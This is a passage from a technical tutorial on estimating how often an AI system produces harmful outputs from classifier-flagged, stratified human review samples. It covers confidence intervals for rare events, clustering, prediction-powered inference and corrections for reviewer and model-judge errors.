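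The formula fails because it assumes that the estimate follows a symmetric bell curve, while the number of unflagged finds is skewed. It is usually zero, one or two, and occasionally four or five. As a result, the interval's *coverage*, the share of samples in which it contains the true rate, is far below 95%. If the true harm rates in the two strata are 20% and 0.1%, the interval contains the overall rate of 0.299% in about 63% of samples. Nearly all the samples where the interval misses the true rate have no unflagged find.

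*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations in which the same kind of interval had coverage below 85% for conditions affecting less than 2% of people. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that the interval's coverage was 92.5% in simulated language model tests with 100 questions, and advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The developer has 2,000 reviewed outputs, but for rare harms the number found to be harmful matters more than the number reviewed.

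### Building an interval from exact limits

For a single stratum, the *Clopper–Pearson* or exact binomial interval avoids the bell curve. If reviewers found $x$ harmful transcripts among $n$, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 2.5\%, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 2.5\% .$$

Reviewers would be very unlikely to find so few harmful transcripts if the harm rate were above $p_U$, or so many if it were below $p_L$. Finding one harmful transcript in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones gives limits of about 0.0025% and 0.56%, or between 25 and 5,500 harmful transcripts among all 990,000 unflagged ones. For the flagged stratum, the limits are 17.6% and 22.6%, or between 1,756 and 2,262 harmful transcripts.

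The simplest way to combine the strata is to add the two lower limits and the two upper limits, which gives 0.18% to 0.78%. This range contains the true overall rate whenever each stratum's interval contains that stratum's true value. Each interval can fail in up to 5% of samples, so the combined range is guaranteed to contain the true rate in 90% of samples, not 95%. If the two draws are independent, the guarantee rises only to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

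To guarantee at least 95% coverage, the developer can use a 97.5% interval in each stratum. The limits are then 17.2% and 23.0% for flagged transcripts and 0.0013% and 0.64% for unflagged ones, and the combined interval is 0.17% to 0.86%. Its upper limit is well above the usual interval's 0.49%. With the example's true rates, the actual coverage is above 99%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) describes the same trade-off for the exact interval on its own, which always reaches its stated coverage but is wider than necessary.

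Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give an error bound that holds for any sample size and any true rate, but the bound can be too wide to be useful. In the running example, it is 4.3 percentage points either way, about 14 times the estimate. It is this wide because it must also hold for strata where half the transcripts are harmful, so it doesn't narrow when harm is rare.

Other methods give narrower intervals but only approximate coverage. Tang (2021), in *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter*, combines limits from the strata of a clinical trial by squaring their distances from the estimates. Applied to a single harm rate, with $u_s$ as the upper limit in stratum $s$, the combined upper limit is

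$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\sum_s Q_s^2\,(u_s - \bar{y}_s)^2} ,$$

and the lower limit works the same way. This is narrower than adding the distances because both strata rarely err far in the same direction at once. With exact 95% limits it gives 0.20% to 0.75%.

Health statisticians face a similar problem with death rates, which they weight by age group. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, note that no exact interval is known for a weighted sum of rare counts. The standard approximation, by Fay and Feuer, starts from the weighted estimate $y$ and its variance $v$:

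$$y = \sum_s \frac{Q_s}{n_s}\,x_s, \qquad v = \sum_s \left(\frac{Q_s}{n_s}\right)^2 x_s .$$

The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that cannot go below zero, with mean $y$ and variance $v$. For the upper limit, the statistician adds one imaginary find with the largest weight, $k$, and takes the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean $y+k$ and variance $v+k^2$. In the example, $k$ is 0.099%, the weight of one unflagged find, and the interval is 0.14% to 0.72%. The lower limit is still too low because the method combines the well-measured flagged stratum with the poorly measured unflagged one. Fay and Feuer never proved that coverage stays at or above 95%, but Talih and colleagues report that it has done so in every simulation so far.

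The self-driving company Waymo has proposed a gamma interval for the rate of rare driving errors, which it estimates by having people review a stratified sample of events flagged by software. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) recommends the interval for safety-critical events, the most important of which may occur fewer than five or ten times in the data. But the calculation assumes that the software misses no errors. A developer who assumed this would leave out the stratum that produces 98% of the variance.

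*The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (Jaworski and Zieliński, 2019) derives limits for the combined rate directly. The shortest interval's coverage is below the stated level for some true rates. Jaworski and Zieliński fix this by including a random number in the calculation, so two analysts with the same data could get different limits.

### When reviewers find no unflagged harm

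In the 37% of samples with no harmful transcript among the unflagged ones, the estimated variance of the unflagged stratum is zero, so the usual interval narrows to about 0.18%–0.22%.

The sample still limits how common unflagged harm can be. If a share $p$ of the unflagged transcripts is harmful, the chance that $n$ reviews find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit

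$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. With 1,000 reviews the limit is 0.3%, so up to 2,970 harmful transcripts could remain among the 990,000 unflagged ones. That is more than the flagged stratum contains. To bring the limit down to 100 transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged transcripts without finding any harm.

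The number three applies only to a one-sided 95% limit. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many documents match a description, uses $2.303/n$ because its method allows a 10% chance of an empty sample. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/n$. A developer who reports such a limit should therefore state the level.

The *bootstrap* does not solve the problem. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the labels that reviewers assigned, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates as the interval. If all 1,000 unflagged labels are "harmless", every new sample of them is harmless too. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same failure for weather events that never occur in a set of climate simulations. Even when reviewers find one harmful transcript among the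 1,000, the bootstrap does poorly because it can only reuse transcripts they saw. Its upper limit in the example is 0.51%.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap coverage was too low in small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumed distribution of possible rates, or the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower than the exact interval. Their Bayesian intervals assume that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely before any review, which is strange when harm is rare. If reviewers check 1,000 unflagged outputs and find no harm, the average harm rate under that assumption is still 0.1%, or one harmful output per 1,000.

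The next table compares the intervals when reviewers find one harmful output in the unflagged stratum and when they find none, assuming they find 200 in the flagged stratum in both cases. The last column gives the intervals' coverage if the true harm rates are 20% in the flagged stratum and 0.1% in the unflagged stratum.

| Method | One unflagged find | No unflagged finds | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
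| Usual interval | 0.10–0.49% | 0.18–0.22% | 63% |
| Bootstrap | 0.18–0.51% | 0.18–0.22% | 63% |
| Gamma | 0.14–0.72% | 0.17–0.52% | over 99% |
| Tang's rule with exact limits | 0.20–0.75% | 0.18–0.57% | over 98% |
| Exact limits added, 97.5% in each stratum | 0.17–0.86% | 0.17–0.66% | over 99% |

Only the last method has guaranteed coverage at every true rate, so it is the safest choice for a published figure. Tang's rule is reasonable for internal monitoring. The developer should choose the method before seeing the labels, because picking the most favorable interval afterward would reduce its coverage.

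### Effective sample size and trimmed weights

The effective sample size that Pinterest monitors depends only on the weights. Another version asks how many randomly drawn transcripts would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{\hat{V}} .$$

In the running example, the effective sample size is about 3,000. Survey statisticians sometimes put this number into the exact binomial formula, a method that Bayer and colleagues compare with the gamma interval. For rare harms, the result can be badly misleading. In the example, the method treats the evidence as about nine harmful transcripts among 3,000 and gives an interval of 0.14% to 0.57%. The upper end is too low because the estimate of how much harm the classifier missed depends on a single harmful transcript found among the unflagged ones. When reviewers find no unflagged harm, the effective sample size comes out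 at about 125,000, from only 2,000 reviews.

A developer can make the estimate depend less on one transcript by *trimming* the weights, which means capping the largest ones. With a cap of 500, the harmful transcript found among the unflagged ones counts as 500 transcripts instead of 990, and the estimate is 2,500. The trimmed estimate will be 490 too low on average, but its standard error falls from 998 to about 516. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error), which combines bias and variance, falls from 998 to about 710.

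Trimming improves the estimate only if the classifier misses few harmful transcripts. If 4,950 unflagged transcripts were harmful instead of 990, the trimmed estimate would average 4,500 when the true total was 6,950. Its typical error would be about 2,700, compared with 2,210 without trimming. Trimming therefore does the most damage when the classifier misses a lot of harm, and the developer reviews unflagged transcripts to find out whether it does.

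The direction of the bias also depends on the formula. If the developer divides by the sum of the trimmed weights, as the Hájek estimator does, the result is 2,500/510,000, or 0.49%, which is too high. Lowering the cap to 10 would return the estimate to the raw share of 10.05%.

Dobi and colleagues handle influential finds better. Their system raises an alert on days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. They then have the sampled items relabeled and send the most influential violations to experts before accepting the change in the estimate as real. A developer could have a second reviewer check the one unflagged find in the same way. Checking only the finds can lower the estimate but not raise it, so the second reviewer should also see some transcripts that the first one called harmless.

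### Many transcripts from one user

The interval in the running example needs no correction for clustering by user, though one user may produce hundreds of transcripts in a week and a few users may account for most of the harmful ones. The developer drew individual transcripts at random and wants the rate for that week only, so the variance formula holds even if one user received every harmful output. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that the need for such a correction depends on how researchers drew the sample, not just on whether the cases are correlated.

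A correction is necessary if the developer draws *users* and reads several transcripts from each. Suppose the developer draws 100 users, with chances proportional to how many unflagged transcripts each has, and reads 10 transcripts per user. The *design effect*, a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the factor by which the variance grows:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(b-1) ,$$

where $b$ is the number of transcripts per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels of two transcripts from the same user. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the 1,000 reviews are worth about 357 independent ones. With no finds, the rule of three then gives a limit of 0.84% instead of 0.3%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses the reduced number in binomial intervals in this way. A sample with no finds contains no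 information about $\rho$, so the developer has to take it from earlier weeks or assume a cautious value.

With enough finds, the developer can estimate the effect from the labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an unweighted average, where $y_{i,c}$ is the label of transcript $i$ from user $c$ and SE is the ordinary standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (y_{i,c}-\bar{y})(y_{j,c}-\bar{y}) .$$

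The extra term grows when labels from the same user tend to agree. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

The formula also needs many clusters, and *GYROval* gives a minimum of about 50. Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered version had correct coverage in small samples. If reviewers find no harm, every term is zero and the interval again has zero width. A developer who uses the bootstrap should resample users, keeping each user's outputs together, as the software library described in *evalci* (2026) does with groups of related questions.

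Clustering also matters when the developer uses this week's sample to predict next week's rate, even if the transcripts were drawn individually. A user who caused most of the harm this week may not return, and another may take that user's place.

### Sampling without replacement

The formulas so far treat each review as a fresh draw, but reviewers never read the same transcript twice. The more of a stratum they read, the less remains unknown. To account for this, the developer multiplies each stratum's variance by the share of it that reviewers did not read:

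$$\hat{V} = \sum_s Q_s^2\left(1-\frac{n_s}{N_s}\right)\frac{\bar{y}_s(1-\bar{y}_s)}{n_s} ,$$

where $N_s$ is the number of transcripts in the stratum. The factor is 0.9 for flagged transcripts and 0.999 for unflagged ones, so the standard error only falls from 0.0998 to 0.0996 percentage points. If reviewers read all 10,000 flagged transcripts, the factor for that stratum would be zero and the developer would know its harm rate exactly. Even then, the overall standard error would be 0.0989, a tiny gain for 9,000 extra reviews.

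The finite-population correction matters more when reviewers read a large part of the stratum that causes most of the uncertainty. Suppose a new product has only 2,000 unflagged transcripts, and reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no harm. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or six harmful transcripts. But if there were five, the chance that all of them were in the unread half would be only about 3%, so the 95% upper limit is four, or 0.2%. The exact binomial limits ignore this effect, so they are slightly too wide and err on the side of caution.

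The correction applies only to the harm rate in the traffic that the developer sampled. That week of traffic is itself a sample of what could have happened, so the system's general harm rate would remain somewhat uncertain even if reviewers read every transcript.

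## Using classifier scores to narrow the interval

The weighted estimate uses only the classifier's flags, but the developer can also convert the underlying scores into predicted probabilities of harm for all million transcripts, including the 998,000 that nobody read. Combining these predictions with the reviewers' labels can narrow the interval without making the estimate depend on the predictions being right, though the gain is often small for rare harms.

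### Averaging the predictions and correcting them

Let $m_i$ be the predicted probability that transcript $i$ is harmful, fixed before anyone reviews it. The *difference estimator* averages the predictions over all traffic, then adds the weighted average gap between the reviewers' labels and the predictions:

$$\hat{R}_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i - m_i}{\pi_i}.$$

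Suppose the predictions add up to 2,000 harmful transcripts in the flagged stratum and 500 in the unflagged one, so the average prediction is 0.25%. Suppose also that the reviewed transcripts have the same average prediction as the rest of their stratum.

| Stratum | Predicted harmful, all traffic | Predicted harmful, reviewed | Found harmful | Gap | Each counts for | Correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
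| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Unflagged | 500 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.495 | 990 | 490 |
| Total | 2,500 | | | | | 490 |

The correction of 490 transcripts is 0.049% of the traffic, and 0.25% + 0.049% = 0.299%.

The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad. Over all the samples the design could produce, the second sum averages $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - m_i)$. Adding the first sum cancels every $m_i$ and leaves the true harm rate. If the classifier gave every transcript a 50% chance of harm, the correction would be −49.701 percentage points and the estimate would still be 0.299%.

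The estimate in the table is the same as the one without scores. In a stratified sample, the formula can be rewritten as

$$\hat{R}_D = \sum_s Q_s\left[\bar{y}_s + \left(\bar{m}_s^{\text{all}} - \bar{m}_s^{\text{reviewed}}\right)\right],$$

so the scores change the estimate only when the reviewed transcripts look riskier or safer than the stratum they came from. If the predictions for the 1,000 unflagged reviews had added up to 0.8 instead of 0.505, the draw would have included more suspicious transcripts than usual. The correction would then be 0.2 × 990 = 198, and the estimate would fall to 0.270%. A developer who has only the flag gains nothing from this method, because every transcript in a stratum then has the same prediction.

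### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few real measurements. For an average, they take the mean prediction on a large unlabeled dataset and subtract the mean prediction error on a small labeled one. They note that this is the difference estimator from survey statistics, and they extend the approach to medians and regression coefficients. With $n$ labeled cases and $N$ unlabeled ones, their 95% interval for an average is

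$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{m-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{m}}{N}} .$$

When $N$ is large, the width depends mostly on how much the prediction errors vary.

The basic version assumes that the labeled cases are a random sample of the population, but an enriched sample is not random. Suppose the predictions for flagged transcripts had averaged 15% instead of 20%. The average prediction over all traffic would be 0.2%, but the unweighted gap among the 2,000 reviewed transcripts would be about 2.5%, so the estimate would be 2.7%. Dividing each gap by the inclusion probability brings the estimate back to 0.299%. Kim's two-stage design weights the gaps in the same way.

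Predictions can also make the estimate less precise. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the condition for a gain when only a small share of cases is labeled at random:

$$\text{Var}(m) < 2\,\text{Cov}(y, m).$$

The model judge from the earlier example, which flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, fails this test. It mislabels about 1% of all transcripts, more than three times the share that are harmful. Using its yes-or-no verdicts as predictions with a simple random sample would multiply the variance by about 3.4.

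*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every prediction by a number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For this judge, the estimate is most precise when $\lambda$ is about 0.21, roughly the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct. This value reduces the number of human reviews needed by 19%, the maximum calculated earlier. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the predictions are biased.

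A judge may be reliable on some transcripts and poor on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, therefore calculate the corrected estimate separately in each stratum, with its own $\lambda_s$, and combine the results using population shares:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_s Q_s\left[\lambda_s \bar{m}_s^{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{y}_s - \lambda_s \bar{m}_s^{\text{reviewed}}\right)\right].$$

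When every $\lambda_s$ equals 1, this is the difference estimator for a stratified sample. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derive its exact variance in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* and adapt Neyman allocation to it. Their rule assigns more reviews to the strata where the prediction errors vary most, rather than those where the labels vary most.

### Why scores help little with missed harm

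If the classifier gives a harmful transcript a score of 0.0001, the gap between label and prediction is 0.9999. Multiplied by the weight of 990, that gap still adds about 990 transcripts to the estimate. Harmful transcripts with scores this low produce almost all the variance in the running example, so even perfect predictions for every flagged transcript would reduce the standard error only from 998 transcripts to 990.

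Better scores for unflagged transcripts would help more, but the threshold limits how much they can. Suppose the predictions are calibrated and the developer flags everything above a probability $t$. Calibrated predictions reduce the variance of the labels by exactly $\text{Var}(m)$. Since no unflagged prediction exceeds $t$, the average of $m^2$ is at most $t$ times the average of $m$, which is the stratum's harm rate $p$. The share of the variance that the correction removes is therefore at most

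$$\frac{tp - p^2}{p - p^2} < t .$$

With a threshold of 10%, the correction removes less than 10% of the unflagged stratum's variance, which lowers its standard error by at most about 5%. Transcripts with high scores would help more, but they are already in the flagged stratum.

The gain can be small. In the earlier example, the harm rate was 0.9% in the borderline band and 0.02% in the low band, but predictions that matched those rates exactly would lower the unflagged variance by only 0.6%. Using the same bands to allocate the reviews reduced the overall standard error by almost 30%.

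Scores also do not make the interval reliable when reviewers find no harmful transcripts in the unflagged sample. In the example, the correction would subtract all 500 harmful transcripts that the classifier predicted in the unflagged stratum, so the developer would still need an upper limit from a method such as the rule of three.

### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

Scores can improve both the choice of transcripts and the calculation afterward, so a study that uses them for both at once cannot show which use helped. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two uses separately on data that people had already labeled in full. Three datasets recorded which of two AI responses people preferred. A fourth recorded whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems, with 1,000 answers from each. The researchers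 hid the labels, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the resulting estimates with the full results. The main tests used labels for a quarter of the items.

The reference method sorted items into ten score bands, sampled each band in proportion to its size and took the weighted average of the human labels. Without the score bands, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for most of the 19 systems. Adding a linear correction to the banded samples reduced the squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible coefficients, calculated from the complete labels. Without score bands, a similar correction fitted to the sampled labels reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. The bands and the correction use largely the same information, so adding one to the other helps little.

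Changing how many labels each band received had larger effects. Liu and colleagues used the scores to predict where labels would vary, and assigned more labels to those bands. The squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top band were close to 1, so the method cut that band's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of its answers.

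These outcomes were much more common than harm usually is. When harm is rare, sampling bands in proportion to their size helps little, as the 0.6% figure shows, so nearly all the benefit has to come from sampling the bands at different rates. The developer then depends more on the scores correctly identifying where harm is rare.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a rare outcome. The method picks one case at a time, favoring those with uncertain predictions, and updates the model after each label. It also uses the model's predictions to correct the estimate. One of the paper's eight datasets had 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. The initial model gave 39 of those frauds a fraud probability below 1%.

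With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 64.6% of 1,000 runs. Coverage was 82.0% and 63.4% for two other methods that used predictions to choose cases. Uniform sampling and prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling both had 92.1% coverage, so using predictions in the estimate did not lower it. Runs that missed the low-scoring frauds produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow, even though the method spread half of the selection probability evenly over all unlabeled transactions. Wu and colleagues left the dataset out of their efficiency comparisons because a narrow interval is not an improvement if it misses the true rate. Their method was more efficient than uniform sampling on five of the other seven datasets, and more efficient than prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling on four.

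### When tuning adds bias

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased if $\lambda$ is chosen without looking at this week's labels. If the developer estimates $\lambda$ from those labels, it is no longer independent of the average prediction it multiplies. When reviewers find one harmful transcript among the unflagged ones, that transcript largely determines $\lambda$, and its score also affects the average prediction. When they find none, the estimated covariance is zero, so $\lambda$ is zero too. The bias from estimating $\lambda$ this way shrinks as the number of labels grows, but the relevant count here is the number of harmful transcripts found, which may be one.

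Tuning also adds noise. When Liu and colleagues fitted a separate coefficient in each of the ten score bands, the squared error on the preference data was 3% to 9% higher than with no correction. A developer who measures harm every week can avoid both problems by setting $\lambda$ from earlier weeks' labels. Sharing one value across several bands also reduces the noise.

Training the classifier on the labels used for the correction is worse, because its errors on those transcripts will be unusually small. Song and colleagues showed this using housing data from 46,418 locations. They trained a model on 2,000 labeled locations and reused 1,000 of them for the correction. For three of the four regression coefficients they estimated, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. Training only on the other 1,000 raised coverage to about 90%. If no separate training data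 exist, the developer can divide the labeled transcripts into groups and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups.

The method by Wu and colleagues avoids this bias by using only earlier labels for each prediction. Updating the model can still make its predictions worse. On three datasets where the first update tended to do this, the method was less efficient than prediction-powered inference, but it was more efficient on all three when the initial model was frozen.

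A pilot can bias the estimate even if the developer does not use scores to compute it. Suppose the developer reviews more transcripts from a stratum when its pilot contains harm and few when it does not. If the developer then pools all the labels, the later reviews tend to lower a high pilot rate, but the few reviews added after a pilot with no harm barely raise its rate, so the estimate is too low on average. Liu and colleagues measured biases of up to 1.83 percentage points from pooling labels after a pilot had set the quotas, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 75% to 91% of the time. The developer can avoid the bias by counting each pilot transcript once and using the later sample to represent the rest of the stratum. This method raised the squared error by about 19% in a test where the pilot did not affect the quotas.

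### Assuming limits on a judge's errors

The difference estimator needs no assumptions about how often a judge is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a method that accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. It uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels to estimate the harm rate $R$, the judge's recall $r$ and its false positive rate $f$ together. The share of transcripts that the judge calls harmful should be

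$$J = f + (r-f)R ,$$

and the method allows only values of $r$ and $f$ within chosen limits. By default, the limits are 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human labels.

On a dataset of unsafe chatbot responses, the constrained method had about 9% lower squared error than leading alternatives, including prediction-powered ones. A version that set separate limits for bands of judge confidence improved on those alternatives by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. But if the limits exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate stays biased even as the sample grows, so an unconstrained method eventually does better.

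When harm is rare, the limits on the false positive rate matter most. Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate calls 1.266% of the traffic harmful. Solving the equation with these rates gives the correct harm rate of 0.299%. If the developer assumes 80% recall, the estimate rises to 0.337%. If the developer instead assumes a false positive rate of 1.1%, with the correct recall, the estimate falls to 0.187%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate changes the estimate more than an error of ten points in recall.

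Reviewers found too few harmful transcripts in the running example to set useful limits. If the judge caught the one harmful unflagged transcript, the default interval for its recall would run from about 35% to 94%. If it also mislabeled 10 of the 999 harmless unflagged transcripts as harmful, the interval for its false positive rate would run from about 0.7% to 1.5%. The width of that interval is several times the 0.1% harm rate among unflagged transcripts.

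Borrowing error rates from another language or product is risky. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared classifier estimates with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Corrections that applied the same error rates to every group exaggerated differences between groups by a factor of up to 3.9, because the classifier's error rates varied between groups. Correcting each group's estimate with its own labeled documents detected 86% of the statistically significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for simple counts. A developer comparing harm rates across languages should review transcripts in each language and calculate a separate correction for it.

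## Allowing for mistakes by reviewers and model judges

The estimate of 0.299% includes one harmful transcript found among those the classifier didn't flag. If a reviewer labeled that transcript harmful by mistake, the estimate would fall to 0.200%. A mistake about one flagged transcript would change the estimate by only 0.001 percentage points.

Even careful reviewers can cause this. Suppose they wrongly call one in a thousand harmless transcripts harmful. Among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts they read, that produces about one false find, which counts as 990 transcripts and adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. The developer would therefore expect the single find in the running example even if the unflagged traffic contained no harm. In the flagged stratum, a false positive rate of 5% would add only 0.04 points.

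Missing harmful transcripts distorts the estimate less than wrongly flagging harmless ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful transcripts in each stratum and make no other mistakes, the estimate averages 0.269%. Wrong flags matter more because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by more than 300 to one, so there are far more opportunities to make them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

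A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can work backward to the true rate. Let $M$ be the measured harm rate, $r$ the reviewers' recall and $f$ their false positive rate. The measured rate includes the harmful transcripts they catch and the harmless ones they mislabel:

$$M = rR + f(1-R).$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides leaves $M - f = (r-f)R$, so

$$R = \frac{M-f}{r-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model judges. It requires $r$ and $f$ to be the average rates for the transcripts being measured. If they come from other transcripts, the developer has to assume that the labeler's rates are the same on both sets. $r$ and $f$ must also differ. If reviewers call harmful and harmless transcripts harmful equally often, $M$ equals $f$ whatever the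 harm rate is, so the labels contain no information about it.

The corrected estimate can change a lot with a single validation result, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had a recall of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false positive rate comes from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been negative.

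The variance formula shows where this uncertainty comes from:

$$\text{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat M) + R^2\,\text{Var}(\hat r) + (1-R)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat f)}{(r-f)^2}.$$

When harm is rare, $R^2$ is tiny and $(1-R)^2$ is almost 1, so the false positive rate matters much more than recall. In the HIV example, those 32 people account for about 80% of the variance.

### When harm is as rare as the mistakes

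In the running example, reviewers called 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts harmful. The table applies the correction to that stratum for several possible false positive rates, assuming 90% recall there and no mistakes in the flagged stratum.

| False positive rate, unflagged | Corrected harm rate, unflagged | Corrected overall rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.111% | 0.310% |
| 0.05% | 0.056% | 0.255% |
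| 0.1% | 0% | 0.200% |
| 0.2% | −0.111% | 0.090% |

The overall rate of 0.090% in the last row looks plausible, but it includes about −1,100 harmful transcripts in the unflagged stratum. That negative count is easy to miss in a report that gives only the overall rate. It doesn't prove that the assumed false positive rate of 0.2% is wrong, because at that rate reviewers would wrongly mark two transcripts as harmful on average, and they could easily mark only one.

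Corrected estimates can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a model judge to check whether recommended items are in a catalog. For a film dataset, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which measures how often pairs of review comments are similar, sets the corrected figure to zero whenever the measured share is below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%. This avoids impossible values but removes only errors that are too low, so the estimate is too high on average when the true share is near zero.

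More validation helps, but measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points requires about 25,000 transcripts already known to be harmless. That is more than 12 times the whole review budget in the example.

Dobi and colleagues work out what label errors would do at Pinterest if 0.1% of views went to violating content. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% and perfect recall would report almost double the true rate. If it missed a tenth of the violations, the measured rate would still be 90% too high, and if it missed half, about 50% too high. In general, the relative error is

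$$\frac{M-R}{R} \approx \frac{f}{R} - (1-r+f).$$

The first term grows without limit as harm becomes rarer, while the second stays below 1 for any judge that does better than chance. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, false positives and missed harms cancel out at a true rate of about 1%, and below that the measured rate is too high. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while maintaining a minimum recall. Experts usually find that the content its judge wrongly flags falls just short of breaking the policy. A rise in the measured rate may therefore still reflect worse content, but Pinterest counts these cases as errors because the metric is meant to follow the written policy.

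Because the correction adds noise, Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and monitors both error rates. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the running example, the measured prevalence is 0.299%, so the false positive threshold is about 0.03%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this threshold would take about 10,000 harmless transcripts with no false positives. A developer with fewer can't tell whether the correction is needed, and would do better to publish the estimate under several plausible error rates.

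### Error rates have to match the stratum

Reviewers are likely to make more mistakes on flagged transcripts because more of them are borderline. Suppose, as in the example, that the true harm rates are 20% for flagged transcripts and 0.1% for unflagged ones. If reviewers catch all the harm but wrongly call 5% of harmless flagged transcripts and 0.1% of harmless unflagged ones harmful, the weighted estimate averages 0.438%.

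If the developer checks the whole review sample against correct labels and pools the results, the false positive rate is about 2.3%, because nearly half of the harmless transcripts in the sample are flagged. Subtracting that from 0.438% gives a harm rate of about −1.9%. The pooled rate applies to the enriched sample, not to the traffic, where only 1% of transcripts are flagged. The average false positive rate in the traffic is 0.139%, and subtracting this rate instead returns the estimate to 0.299%. Correcting each stratum with its own error rates gives the same answer.

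The validation sample therefore has to be a probability sample too. Pinterest draws its validation sample from the daily sample and applies the same weights, because a set of test cases chosen for convenience would misstate the error rates if mistakes are more common on risky or widely viewed content. The error rates must also be measured in the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) calculates that if a judge reports defects in 10% of turns, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. The paper treats this only as an order of magnitude, because it measured the judge's recall per type of defect and the formula needs recall per turn.

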